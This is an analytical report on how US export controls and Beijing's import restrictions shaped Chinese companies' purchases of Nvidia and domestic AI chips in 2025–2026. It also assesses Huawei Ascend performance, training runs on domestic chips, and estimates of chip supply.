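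This was possible because US export law dealt mainly with goods that cross borders. For nearly twenty years, US policy had not treated supplying computing power through the cloud as an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, described remote access as a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not get the chips themselves.

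Beijing had little reason to object to Chinese developers renting foreign chips overseas. This gave them the training capacity they lacked and kept those chips out of mainland data centres, where they would compete with domestic ones. The instruction to keep most H200s outside the mainland suggests that officials cared more about where the chips were than about whether Chinese companies used them.

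Beijing's import restrictions may have moved some Chinese companies' spending on Nvidia products out of the mainland without reducing it. According to Nvidia's accounts, customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, bought $7.9 billion of its products in the quarter to July 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier, even though it was selling hardly any H200s in China. That total covers all of Nvidia's products, wherever it shipped them. US senators have also criticised Trump for allowing AI chips to go to Chinese companies' overseas units, which suggests that Washington did not always apply the presumption of refusal in the January rule.

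### The November 2026 rule

Washington closed most of this route on 19 November 2026, when its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect. The requirement applies once a centre provides these companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's jobs across linked sites.

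The rule also covers chips already installed. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that served Chinese customers above the threshold before the rule was published must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Exporters also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. Most of the overseas data centres that Chinese companies used were in South-East Asia.

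AI developers felt the effects within days. Z.AI, a Beijing start-up, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot AI warned that without overseas computing power the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, Reuters reported. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

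### The 2027 budgets

On 2 December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers. The article, published by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), relied on four people familiar with the matter and linked the change to the new American restrictions.

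Tencent's plans are the most detailed. One source said it had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Two sources said it was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese chips. Half of 30 billion yuan is 15 billion, more than twice Cambricon's 2025 revenue. If Tencent lost all access to Nvidia chips, most of the rest would move too.

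| Company | Amount it may move | Suppliers expected to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Up to half of its Nvidia budget | Enflame, which Tencent backs; Huawei stays its largest domestic supplier |
| Alibaba | Part of an overseas Nvidia budget larger than Tencent's | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Part of its budget | Its own chips, with Huawei and Cambricon still supplying it |

Much of the money would go to companies that the buyers own or back. Alibaba and ByteDance can adapt their in-house chips to their own models and keep the profit that would otherwise go to Nvidia or Huawei. These advantages would give them a good commercial reason to choose domestic chips once they cannot count on American ones.

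These are plans rather than purchases. The companies had not decided how much to move and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Domestic factories may also be unable to supply enough chips, partly because the same rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

Not all of the money that companies stop spending on Nvidia chips will go to Chinese chipmakers. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to grow more slowly, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. If a company loses access to Nvidia chips and cuts its budget, domestic chips will make up a larger share of its purchases even if it doesn't buy more of them.

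The same three companies had reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards from Nvidia by October, at a list price of over $35 billion, or about $11,700 a card. US rules allow sales of this weaker product. The size of the order is hard to reconcile with Tencent's much smaller budget for 2027, unless Alibaba and ByteDance placed most of it or the companies did not expect to receive all the cards. The order suggests that they would still choose Nvidia for much of their ordinary AI work if they could. It is unclear whether Beijing will let the cards in, since a year earlier the CAC had told companies to cancel orders for the similar RTX Pro 6000D.

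### American fees and conditions

The H200 case is good evidence about Beijing only if American conditions did not keep buyers away. Washington's 25% share comes to about $6,750 on a $27,000 chip. That might have deterred companies with a cheaper choice, but Trump announced the charge when he allowed the sales, and companies still ordered more than two million chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The eight chips would have cost $216,000 at the official price. Buyers who would consider paying that much for a server were not staying away because of Washington's share.

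Other conditions probably did cause delay. Nvidia must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. The buyer must screen remote users of the chips, and the licence application must list any who are in China or seven other places. A cloud company such as Alibaba could therefore have to give the US government its customers' names, and Beijing might well object. MERICS reported that extra security reviews in Washington had delayed some exports. In May, one of Reuters' sources said that changes on the American side had helped turn Beijing against the purchases, but could not say what had changed.

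Washington capped sales at half the number of chips Nvidia ships to American users, which would also have kept them well below what companies ordered. Nvidia would have needed to ship four million chips in the United States to fill orders for two million, and 1.5 million to supply even the 750,000 that ten companies could buy under the May licences. Washington's rules therefore explain part of the gap between the two million chips ordered and the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Beijing's rules then kept most of those 600,000 from going any further.

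### Stockpiles and anticipation

Stockpiles matter most in the H20 case. They explain the H200's absence poorly, since companies with enough chips would not have placed large orders, rented capacity abroad and pushed up grey-market prices.

Anticipation is a bigger problem for the November 2026 case. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on 12 January that would let BIS regulate remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Nvidia had also acted before the government did, reportedly telling foreign cloud companies in early November to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A week before the rule took effect, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* confirmed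 that it was coming.

Chinese companies therefore had ten months to prepare. They may have bought some of their domestic chips earlier in 2026 in case they lost their overseas capacity. If so, the rule influenced purchases before it took effect, and the December budgets show only part of its impact. Chinese officials may also have been preparing. If they expected Washington to end overseas rental, they would have had a reason in July to start admitting some H200s for training.

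Beijing was still restricting the H200 when Washington acted, which is the hardest complication to set aside. A company that lost its rented chips in Malaysia would normally have tried to import Nvidia chips instead, and hundreds of thousands of suitable ones were in Hong Kong. Washington's rule explains why Tencent had to change its 2027 plans in November, but Beijing's import restrictions are also needed to explain why the money was to go to Enflame and Huawei rather than to H200s for data centres in China.

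### The argument that US controls created the domestic market

For years as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that Chinese companies had been content to buy from Nvidia until Washington stopped them, and that export controls had given the market to Huawei. He had left the post by November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). His best evidence comes from before 2022. Beijing had been promoting domestic semiconductors since at least 2014 without persuading buyers to switch, and eight years later Nvidia still had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips, by its own estimate.

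The companies' behaviour since then supports Huang's argument. They tested domestic chips more seriously after Washington cut off the H20, ordered huge numbers of H200s as soon as Washington allowed it, and rewrote their budgets within two weeks of the remote-access rule. Each time, they bought American chips when they could and turned to Chinese ones when Washington made that difficult. Huang was not neutral, since Nvidia stood to gain billions from looser controls, but these companies had no reason to help him make his point.

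Those who disagree reply that the H200 directly tested this argument, and that the argument failed. Washington reopened the market, buyers were eager, and Beijing kept the chips out. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that H200 sales did not appear to be altering China's push to build its own AI technology, so they would not achieve the aim of keeping Chinese companies on American chips. Lutnick similarly told the Senate that Beijing wanted companies to keep investing in domestic industry. He had a motive to blame Beijing, since his own government's conditions had also slowed the sales, but the chips in Hong Kong support his account.

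### The argument that Beijing would have done it anyway

This view holds that Beijing would have replaced American chips anyway once its own were good enough, and that export controls at most changed the date. Rhodium Group, a research company, observed in *All In* that Washington tightened its controls in October 2023 believing that time was on its side, even as China was trying to replace American technology faster. What Chinese officials did in 2025 and 2026 fits this view. They objected to the H20 when domestic chips could match it, and admitted the H200 only for training, where domestic chips could not match it.

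If Beijing will replace Nvidia regardless, selling advanced chips to China gives Chinese AI developers more computing power without winning lasting customers. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized the H200 sales, arguing that every chip that goes to China leaves one fewer for American companies and narrows the US lead in AI.

Huang's side can reasonably answer that Beijing refused the H200 after more than three years of controls, during which Washington had banned one Nvidia chip after another and had stopped and restarted H20 sales within three months. A government with that experience would hesitate to let its largest companies depend on another American chip, even if the offer was good. The remote-access rule then cut off a second source of supply within a year of the H200 decision. Beijing's refusal in 2026 therefore does not show what it would have done if Washington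 had never imposed controls.

The history before 2022 is not decisive either, because Chinese AI chips were then too weak for most buyers to consider. Even without export controls, Beijing might have started pressing companies to switch in 2025 because domestic chips had become usable. But those chips improved partly because customers who could not get enough from Nvidia bought them and adapted software to them. Without the controls, Huawei and Cambricon would probably have had fewer such customers and improved their chips more slowly.

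The controls probably did more than Beijing's instructions to make private companies willing to pay for domestic chips, while Beijing did more to keep them from returning to foreign chips once Washington relaxed the controls. The chips in Hong Kong could provide a better test than any case so far. If Beijing released them all and companies cut their orders from Huawei and Cambricon, that would show they had been buying domestic chips mainly because they had to. If they kept those orders, the domestic market would no longer depend on either government's restrictions.

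## Tests of domestic chips and estimates of their supply

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can move their 2027 budgets to domestic chips only if the chips can handle their workloads and factories can make enough of them. Most of the evidence on performance comes from companies that sell the chips or train models on them. Supply is harder to judge because Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes.

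### How Huawei links 384 chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. According to Verdict, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company would meet demand with very large linked systems, built with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China.

In an ordinary AI data centre, fast links connect the eight or so chips inside a server, and much slower ones connect the servers. Work that needs constant exchange between chips must stay within one server or slow down. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 largely removes this limit for 384 chips. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Huawei and the inference company SiliconFlow, describe the design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*:

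1. Each of 48 servers holds eight Ascend 910 chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Each Ascend is a package of two processor dies, the layout of the 910C.
2. The servers fill 12 racks. Four more racks hold only switches, in seven groups of 16.
3. Each switch chip in a server belongs to one group and has a link to all 16 switches in it.
4. Each of those 16 switches has 48 ports, one for every server, so data needs to pass through only one of them to get from any server to any other.

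Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the extra delay is under a microsecond.

The design suits mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, or word fragment. DeepSeek's R1 model has 256 experts in a layer and uses eight at a time. Huawei put one expert on each of 320 dies, duplicating some to even out the load. Each die then has little to read from memory, but the system must send every token across the network to the right experts and collect the results. That traffic could cancel out the gain if the links between servers are slow.

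### Speed and power use compared with Nvidia's systems

Zuo and colleagues ran R1 on 256 of the 384 chips and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800. They did not test the Nvidia chips.

| System | Reading prompts, tokens per second per chip | Writing answers, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H100 with SGLang, an open-source inference program | 6,288 | 2,172 |
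| H800, DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| H800, DeepSeek's performance test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

Huawei's chip was about 10% slower than the H100 at both tasks. It was faster than the H800 in DeepSeek's live service, which, unlike a test, has to cope with uneven traffic. The paper's abstract gives a higher projection of 6,688 tokens per second for reading prompts, which assumes a perfectly even load on all the experts.

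The researchers put more weight on output per unit of rated arithmetic speed, where CloudMatrix came first. When writing answers, it produced 1.29 tokens per second per teraFLOPS, against 1.10 for the H100. This is good evidence that Huawei's software and network waste little of the chip's capacity. But writing speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so dividing by arithmetic speed favours chips with slow arithmetic. The ratio also doesn't show how much output buyers get for the money they spend on chips and electricity.

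The writing test allowed about 50 milliseconds per token. When the researchers cut this limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second because each chip could serve fewer users at once. They had compressed the model's numbers to eight bits to speed it up. On 16 standard tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics, the compressed model scored within about two points of DeepSeek's official service.

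The extra chips increase the electricity use of Huawei's system. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a newer system that links 72 chips, and uses more than twice as much energy per calculation. Even with half-price electricity, an operator would therefore pay more for power than with Nvidia's system doing the same work.

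### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A claim that a model "runs on" domestic chips can refer to any of three stages. Pre-training is the longest and most demanding, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then teaches it to follow instructions and takes much less computing. The last stage is inference. In mid-June 2026, domestic chips were already common in inference, but no leading Chinese model was known to have had its pre-training on them, wrote Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

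Pre-training is harder than inference partly because all the chips work on one job and wait for each other at every step. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and one of 50,000 about every 53 minutes. Each failure can halt the whole run until engineers restart it from a saved copy. In inference, a failed chip affects only the users it was serving.

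Developers have since described several training runs on domestic chips, including some from before June.

| Model | Who trained it | Stage on domestic chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3 | China Telecom | Full training | Ascend 910B |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training | Domestic, type not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Huawei and research institutes | Post-training | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |
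| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | Pre-training to inference | 50,000 domestic chips |
| Xing 4.1 | China Telecom | Pre-training to inference | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs for pre-training |

### China Telecom's Xing 4.1

China Telecom has published the most detail. Its technical report, *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), describes a model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The company chose the model's shape to suit the 910C, which is strong at multiplying large tables of numbers but weaker at other arithmetic and at reading memory. Its engineers used 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, so the chips did fewer but larger multiplications. This change alone raised training throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by about 10%.

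China Telecom also changed how the chips share the work. A common method places different layers on different groups of chips and passes data from one group to the next. Each training step runs forwards through the layers and then backwards, so the last groups are idle at the start and end of the step, and the first groups are idle in the middle while they wait for results to come back. With four groups and eight batches of data, the chips are idle 27% of the time (3/11). The company instead spread every layer over many chips, which collect the layer's parameters just before using them. Most of this traffic stays on the fast links inside each linked system, and only combined results cross the slower links between systems.

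In tests on 1,024 chips, the new arrangement cut the time for one training step from 36.4 to 31.8 seconds. The engineers then found that several chips were repeating the same calculation while updating the parameters. Giving each such calculation to a single chip cut the time to 28.9 seconds. Two further changes, which they tested separately, reduced it to 26.9 and 24.5 seconds.

A simpler fix, reserving cores on each server's ordinary processors for training, raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 AI chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. These processors prepare data and send work to the AI chips, and background programs sometimes delay them. Delays matter more in a large cluster because a hold-up in one server can keep thousands of chips waiting.

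The South Korean news site iNews24, citing Global Times, put the total gain in training throughput at 15–30%. The range is believable, since the improvement from 36.4 to 28.9 seconds is a 26% gain. On 8,192 chips, a gain of 15–30% would be equivalent to adding about 1,200 to 2,500 chips. But China Telecom measured these gains against its own earlier set-ups on Ascend chips. They indicate how much unsuitable software and model designs had slowed training, not how long the same run would take on Nvidia chips.

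Some of the largest gains reported in *TeleChat to Xing4* are for inference and come from a Huawei simulator. They include a 4.68-fold increase in the speed of reading very long prompts. *TeleChat to Xing4* warns that a real service may achieve smaller gains.

Xing 4.1 also did well in outside tests. In November 2026 it tied for third in agent tasks on the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, with 96.2 points to the leaders' 96.6, and came third in coding, according to the technology outlet Zhidongxi. The joint leaders in agent tasks were "Flash" models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, a label usually given to lighter versions. Xing's predecessor TeleChat3, which China Telecom trained on the older Ascend 910B, lagged behind leading US models on key tests, according to KrASIA's *China Telecom trains AI models on Huawei chips*.

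### Meituan, ByteDance and Zhipu

Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, reported a much bigger run. On 30 June 2026, two weeks after Shen's article, it released LongCat 2.0, a model with more than a trillion parameters. It said it used a cluster of 50,000 domestic cards for everything from pre-training to inference, according to Chinesepress.com's *DeepSeek Reported to Buy 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT Chips* (2026). The report does not name the chipmaker, perhaps because of Washington's warning about using Ascend chips.

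An earlier Meituan model gives some idea of the engineering involved. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company trained it on tens of thousands of accelerators in under 30 days, with the system available 98.48% of the time. Over 30 days, that would be about 11 hours of downtime. Software found faults and restarted the job automatically. It also used idle moments to check for silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting a fault. Such checks are especially useful on unfamiliar hardware, but these results may not carry over to LongCat 2.0.

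ByteDance disclosed in December 2026 that it had pre-trained Seed-OSS, a family of open models it released in 2025, on domestic chips. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of its Seed research team, said the experience would help with larger runs on the next generation of domestic chips, Yicai reported. ByteDance was therefore training some models on domestic chips while buying more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company. Seed-OSS has only 36 billion parameters, so it is weaker evidence than LongCat 2.0 that domestic chips can train the largest models.

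Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, may provide a better test. Bloomberg reported in July that the company had built a data centre of about 1 gigawatt with domestic chips and was using the finished part to train GLM models. That would mean a leading developer was training its main models on domestic hardware, although the report does not make clear whether this includes pre-training.

### DeepSeek's experience with Ascend

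The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried without success to train a new model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. A year later it still relied mainly on Nvidia chips for training, according to Bianews' *DeepSeek to Buy 160,000 Huawei AI Chips* (2026).

In June 2026, a team from Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, which takes far more memory and communication between chips than updating a small part of them. But most of the model's knowledge came from pre-training. The report is based on a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which promotes local industry.

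DeepSeek has worked mostly on inference. On 26 November 2026 it published code that processes long prompts at up to 425 teraFLOPS on Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips. Yicai put this at 98.5% of the hardware's peak, which implies a peak of about 431 teraFLOPS. The specialist Glenn Lockwood's technical notes, *ascend 910*, list a 16-bit peak of 547 teraFLOPS for the 950DT, a version of the chip for training and inference. DeepSeek's result would be 78% of that. The two peaks may refer to different versions of the chip or different clock speeds.

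Even the lower percentage is strong, but it applies to one routine, and a full service also spends time moving data and waiting for requests. The brokerage CITIC Securities reported similarly high use of the 950DT's arithmetic capacity in DeepSeek's inference software, but said that a gap with advanced foreign chips remained. Software that already uses 98% of a chip's capacity has little room to improve, so closing that gap would take better chips or more of them.

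### The software barrier and FlagOS

Developers who leave Nvidia have to replace its operators, the basic routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices or sorting results. Lin Yonghua, deputy director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told Caijing in October 2026 that few chipmakers other than Nvidia could maintain a library of about 1,400 operators on their own. Model developers had to set up a separate team for each chipmaker, and chipmakers had to repeat the work for each new model.

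Lin founded FlagOS, an open-source project meant to let programmers do this work once. They write an operator in Triton, a language not tied to one maker's chips, and a compiler translates it for each chip. Plug-ins connect the operators to common frameworks such as PyTorch. Lin said one or two engineers could connect a new chip in two to three weeks. FlagOS supports 35 chips from 21 makers, according to iNews24.

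Version 2.2, released in September 2026, expanded the library from 564 to 1,454 operators. In tests on ten kinds of chip, individual operators ran 27% faster on average, according to China.com's *FlagOS 2.2 Lets Frontier Models and Diverse Computing Power Evolve Together* (2026). In a test of a whole model, the project doubled the speed of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash on the old Ascend 910B. Such gains could keep existing chips useful for longer.

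Shared code is still often slower than a chipmaker's own. The project used AI to generate 765 operators in one quarter, of which 416 (54%) gave accurate results on at least five domestic chips and reached 80% of the speed of the makers' versions. An operator running at 80% of that speed needs 25% more chips to do the same work in the same time. Lin considers poor awareness of FlagOS a bigger obstacle than technology, but judging by these results, technical work remains.

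Huawei has tried to make its software easier to adopt. In September 2025 it promised to open up CANN, its counterpart to CUDA, by the end of the year. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Huawei also contributed a plug-in system to vLLM, a popular open-source inference program.

Getting a new model to run on domestic chips is now often quick. According to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day of its release in November 2026. The model was small, and same-day support means only that it runs. Making it run fast usually takes longer, and pre-training needs further operators and reliable communication among thousands of chips.

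### Developers' own tests and independent ones

Companies choose which results to publish, and they rarely announce failed training runs. A successful run may also have depended on earlier experiments on Nvidia chips, which a developer could leave out of its account. Outsiders cannot find this missing information by testing the finished model, because its answers do not show which chips it was trained on. SuperCLUE's results for Xing 4.1 are independent evidence that the model is good, but China Telecom might have trained an equally good one faster or more cheaply on Nvidia hardware.

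A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same data with both kinds of chip and reporting the time, electricity, failures and cost. No such test of a large model is publicly known. FlagOS compares operators across many chips, but it depends on chipmakers' cooperation. According to Lockwood's notes, Malaysia was evaluating the Ascend 910C for a national AI programme in September 2026. If Malaysia publishes the results, they could provide a test by a buyer outside China.

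Customers' decisions also provide evidence. Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, and DeepSeek helped define the linked system that will use it, but DeepSeek plans to use its 950DTs only for inference. This suggests that its engineers still trust Nvidia more for training. Meituan's decision to risk a model of over a trillion parameters on domestic chips suggests greater confidence in them, though it may not have been able to get enough Nvidia chips.

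### Estimates of output in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of supply differ mainly because some count finished cards and others try to work out what factories can make.

| Source | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Cards shipped by Chinese vendors | 1.65 million | At most 1.3 million in the first half |
| UBS | Domestic chips shipped | About 1.7 million | – |
| DIGITIMES | High-end cloud chips shipped by Chinese vendors | About 0.9 million | 2.12 million |
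| Jeffrey Kessler, US Commerce Department | Huawei AI chips that could be made | At most 200,000 | – |
| Bloomberg's sources | Ascend dies Huawei planned to produce | – | Up to 1.6 million |

The UBS estimate, which Sina Finance reported without explaining the method, is so close to IDC's count that the two may use similar data. UBS also expected more than 10 million domestic chips in 2030, which implies average growth of about 43% a year. Morgan Stanley's forecast of 4.8 million in 2027 would require faster growth, 68% a year from UBS's 2025 figure.

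Kessler's figure, which he gave Congress in June 2025, is a quarter of the 812,000 Huawei cards that IDC counted for that year. His figure was for manufacturing capacity, while IDC's count would include cards Huawei built from stockpiled dies. Kessler also had an interest in a low number, because he was defending the export controls his department ran.

Bloomberg's September 2025 figure of 1.6 million counts dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip package. Each 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies are enough for at most 800,000 910Cs. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of 2026. If all of them were 910Cs, they would have required over 1.1 million dies. Huawei must therefore have exceeded its plan, drawn on stock or sold many single-die chips.

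An estimate based on factory capacity starts from the silicon wafers on which a factory makes the dies:

chips = wafers × dies per wafer × share of dies that work ÷ dies per chip

For example, a factory might process 100,000 wafers a year with 80 dies on each. If 40% of the dies work, the factory gets 3.2 million good dies, enough for 1.6 million two-die chips. If 20% work, it gets half as many. Manufacturers keep this share secret, so careful analysts can reach very different totals from the same number of wafers.

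### Advanced manufacturing at SMIC

SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker and the main domestic option for advanced AI chips. Sources disagree about how much it has contributed so far. SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC had made the dies for the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and that all the chips obtained by US officials, the analysis company TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through the company Sophgo. Lockwood's notes attribute the 910C's dies to SMIC. Both accounts could be right for different batches if Huawei used up its TSMC stock before moving to SMIC.

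Foreign export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced production machines, but its technology has improved. TechInsights analysed the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip, confirmed that SMIC had made it with a new process called N+3, and compared that process with the industry's 5-nanometre processes.

Success with a phone chip does not guarantee good results with AI chips, which are much larger. In a simple model, the share of working dies is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of 1 cm² dies work, but only 30% of 6 cm² dies do. Designers can still sell some faulty dies as slower chips by switching off the damaged parts.

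### High-bandwidth memory

Each finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies. The 910C has eight stacks. If Huawei had enough processor dies for 1.6 million chips but 8 million memory stacks, it could finish only 1 million chips. More processor dies from SMIC would not raise that number until Huawei obtained more memory.

Huawei relied on Samsung for much of this memory until the United States restricted sales in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. In 2026, shortages of high-end memory and other components limited production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands, according to Kuai Keji's *DeepSeek to Build the Largest Ascend Cluster* (2026).

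Some developers are designing models that need less memory. The Shanghai company MiniMax redesigned its M4 model to store a quarter as much working data per token as the previous version, and moved most of that data to cheaper solid-state drives. MiniMax said this made the model 4.48 times as fast at reading prompts and eight times as fast at writing. But in December 2026 its founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and blamed a lack of computing power.

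### TSMC and Samsung after November 2026

In November 2026, the US remote-access rule also made it harder for Chinese companies that were still free to use foreign factories to have chips made at TSMC and Samsung. The change mainly affects designers other than Huawei, which had already lost legal access to TSMC.

It could still affect Huawei indirectly. A designer that loses its place at TSMC has to redesign its chip for SMIC's process, which can take a year or more, and then compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity. Alibaba and ByteDance want to spend more on their own chips in 2027. If SMIC has to make those chips, they may partly replace Huawei's output instead of adding to the total.

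### DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 chips

DeepSeek's plan would draw heavily on this supply. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, as summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei commented. The chips would use only part of the site's planned capacity of about 1 gigawatt.

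At 547 teraFLOPS each, the chips would provide about 88 exaFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to 88,000 Nvidia H200s. They would have the memory bandwidth of about 133,000 H200s, which matters more for generating answers. Both figures are well below the 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong.

DeepSeek's order would take more than half of Huawei's 950DTs if Huawei made 300,000 in 2026, and about a quarter if it made 600,000. Huawei also has to supply other customers and has tried to export a small number. Kuai Keji therefore expected delivery to take more than a year. DeepSeek has said that a shortage of high-end computing power severely limits its V4-Pro service, and that it expects to cut the service's price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems are available in volume.

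State buyers are also increasing their orders. On 20 November 2026 China Mobile began a tender for 52,160 AI cards in large linked systems, about 2.5 times as many as in its previous round. China Telecom had already started a tender for 5,248 AI servers worth up to 25.8 billion yuan. Not all of these orders will go to Huawei, but other domestic suppliers also need advanced manufacturing and memory.

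Huawei could therefore fill the order if it spreads delivery over 2027, but DeepSeek is unlikely to have the whole cluster running before then. Delivery over 12 months would average about 13,000 chips a month for this one customer.
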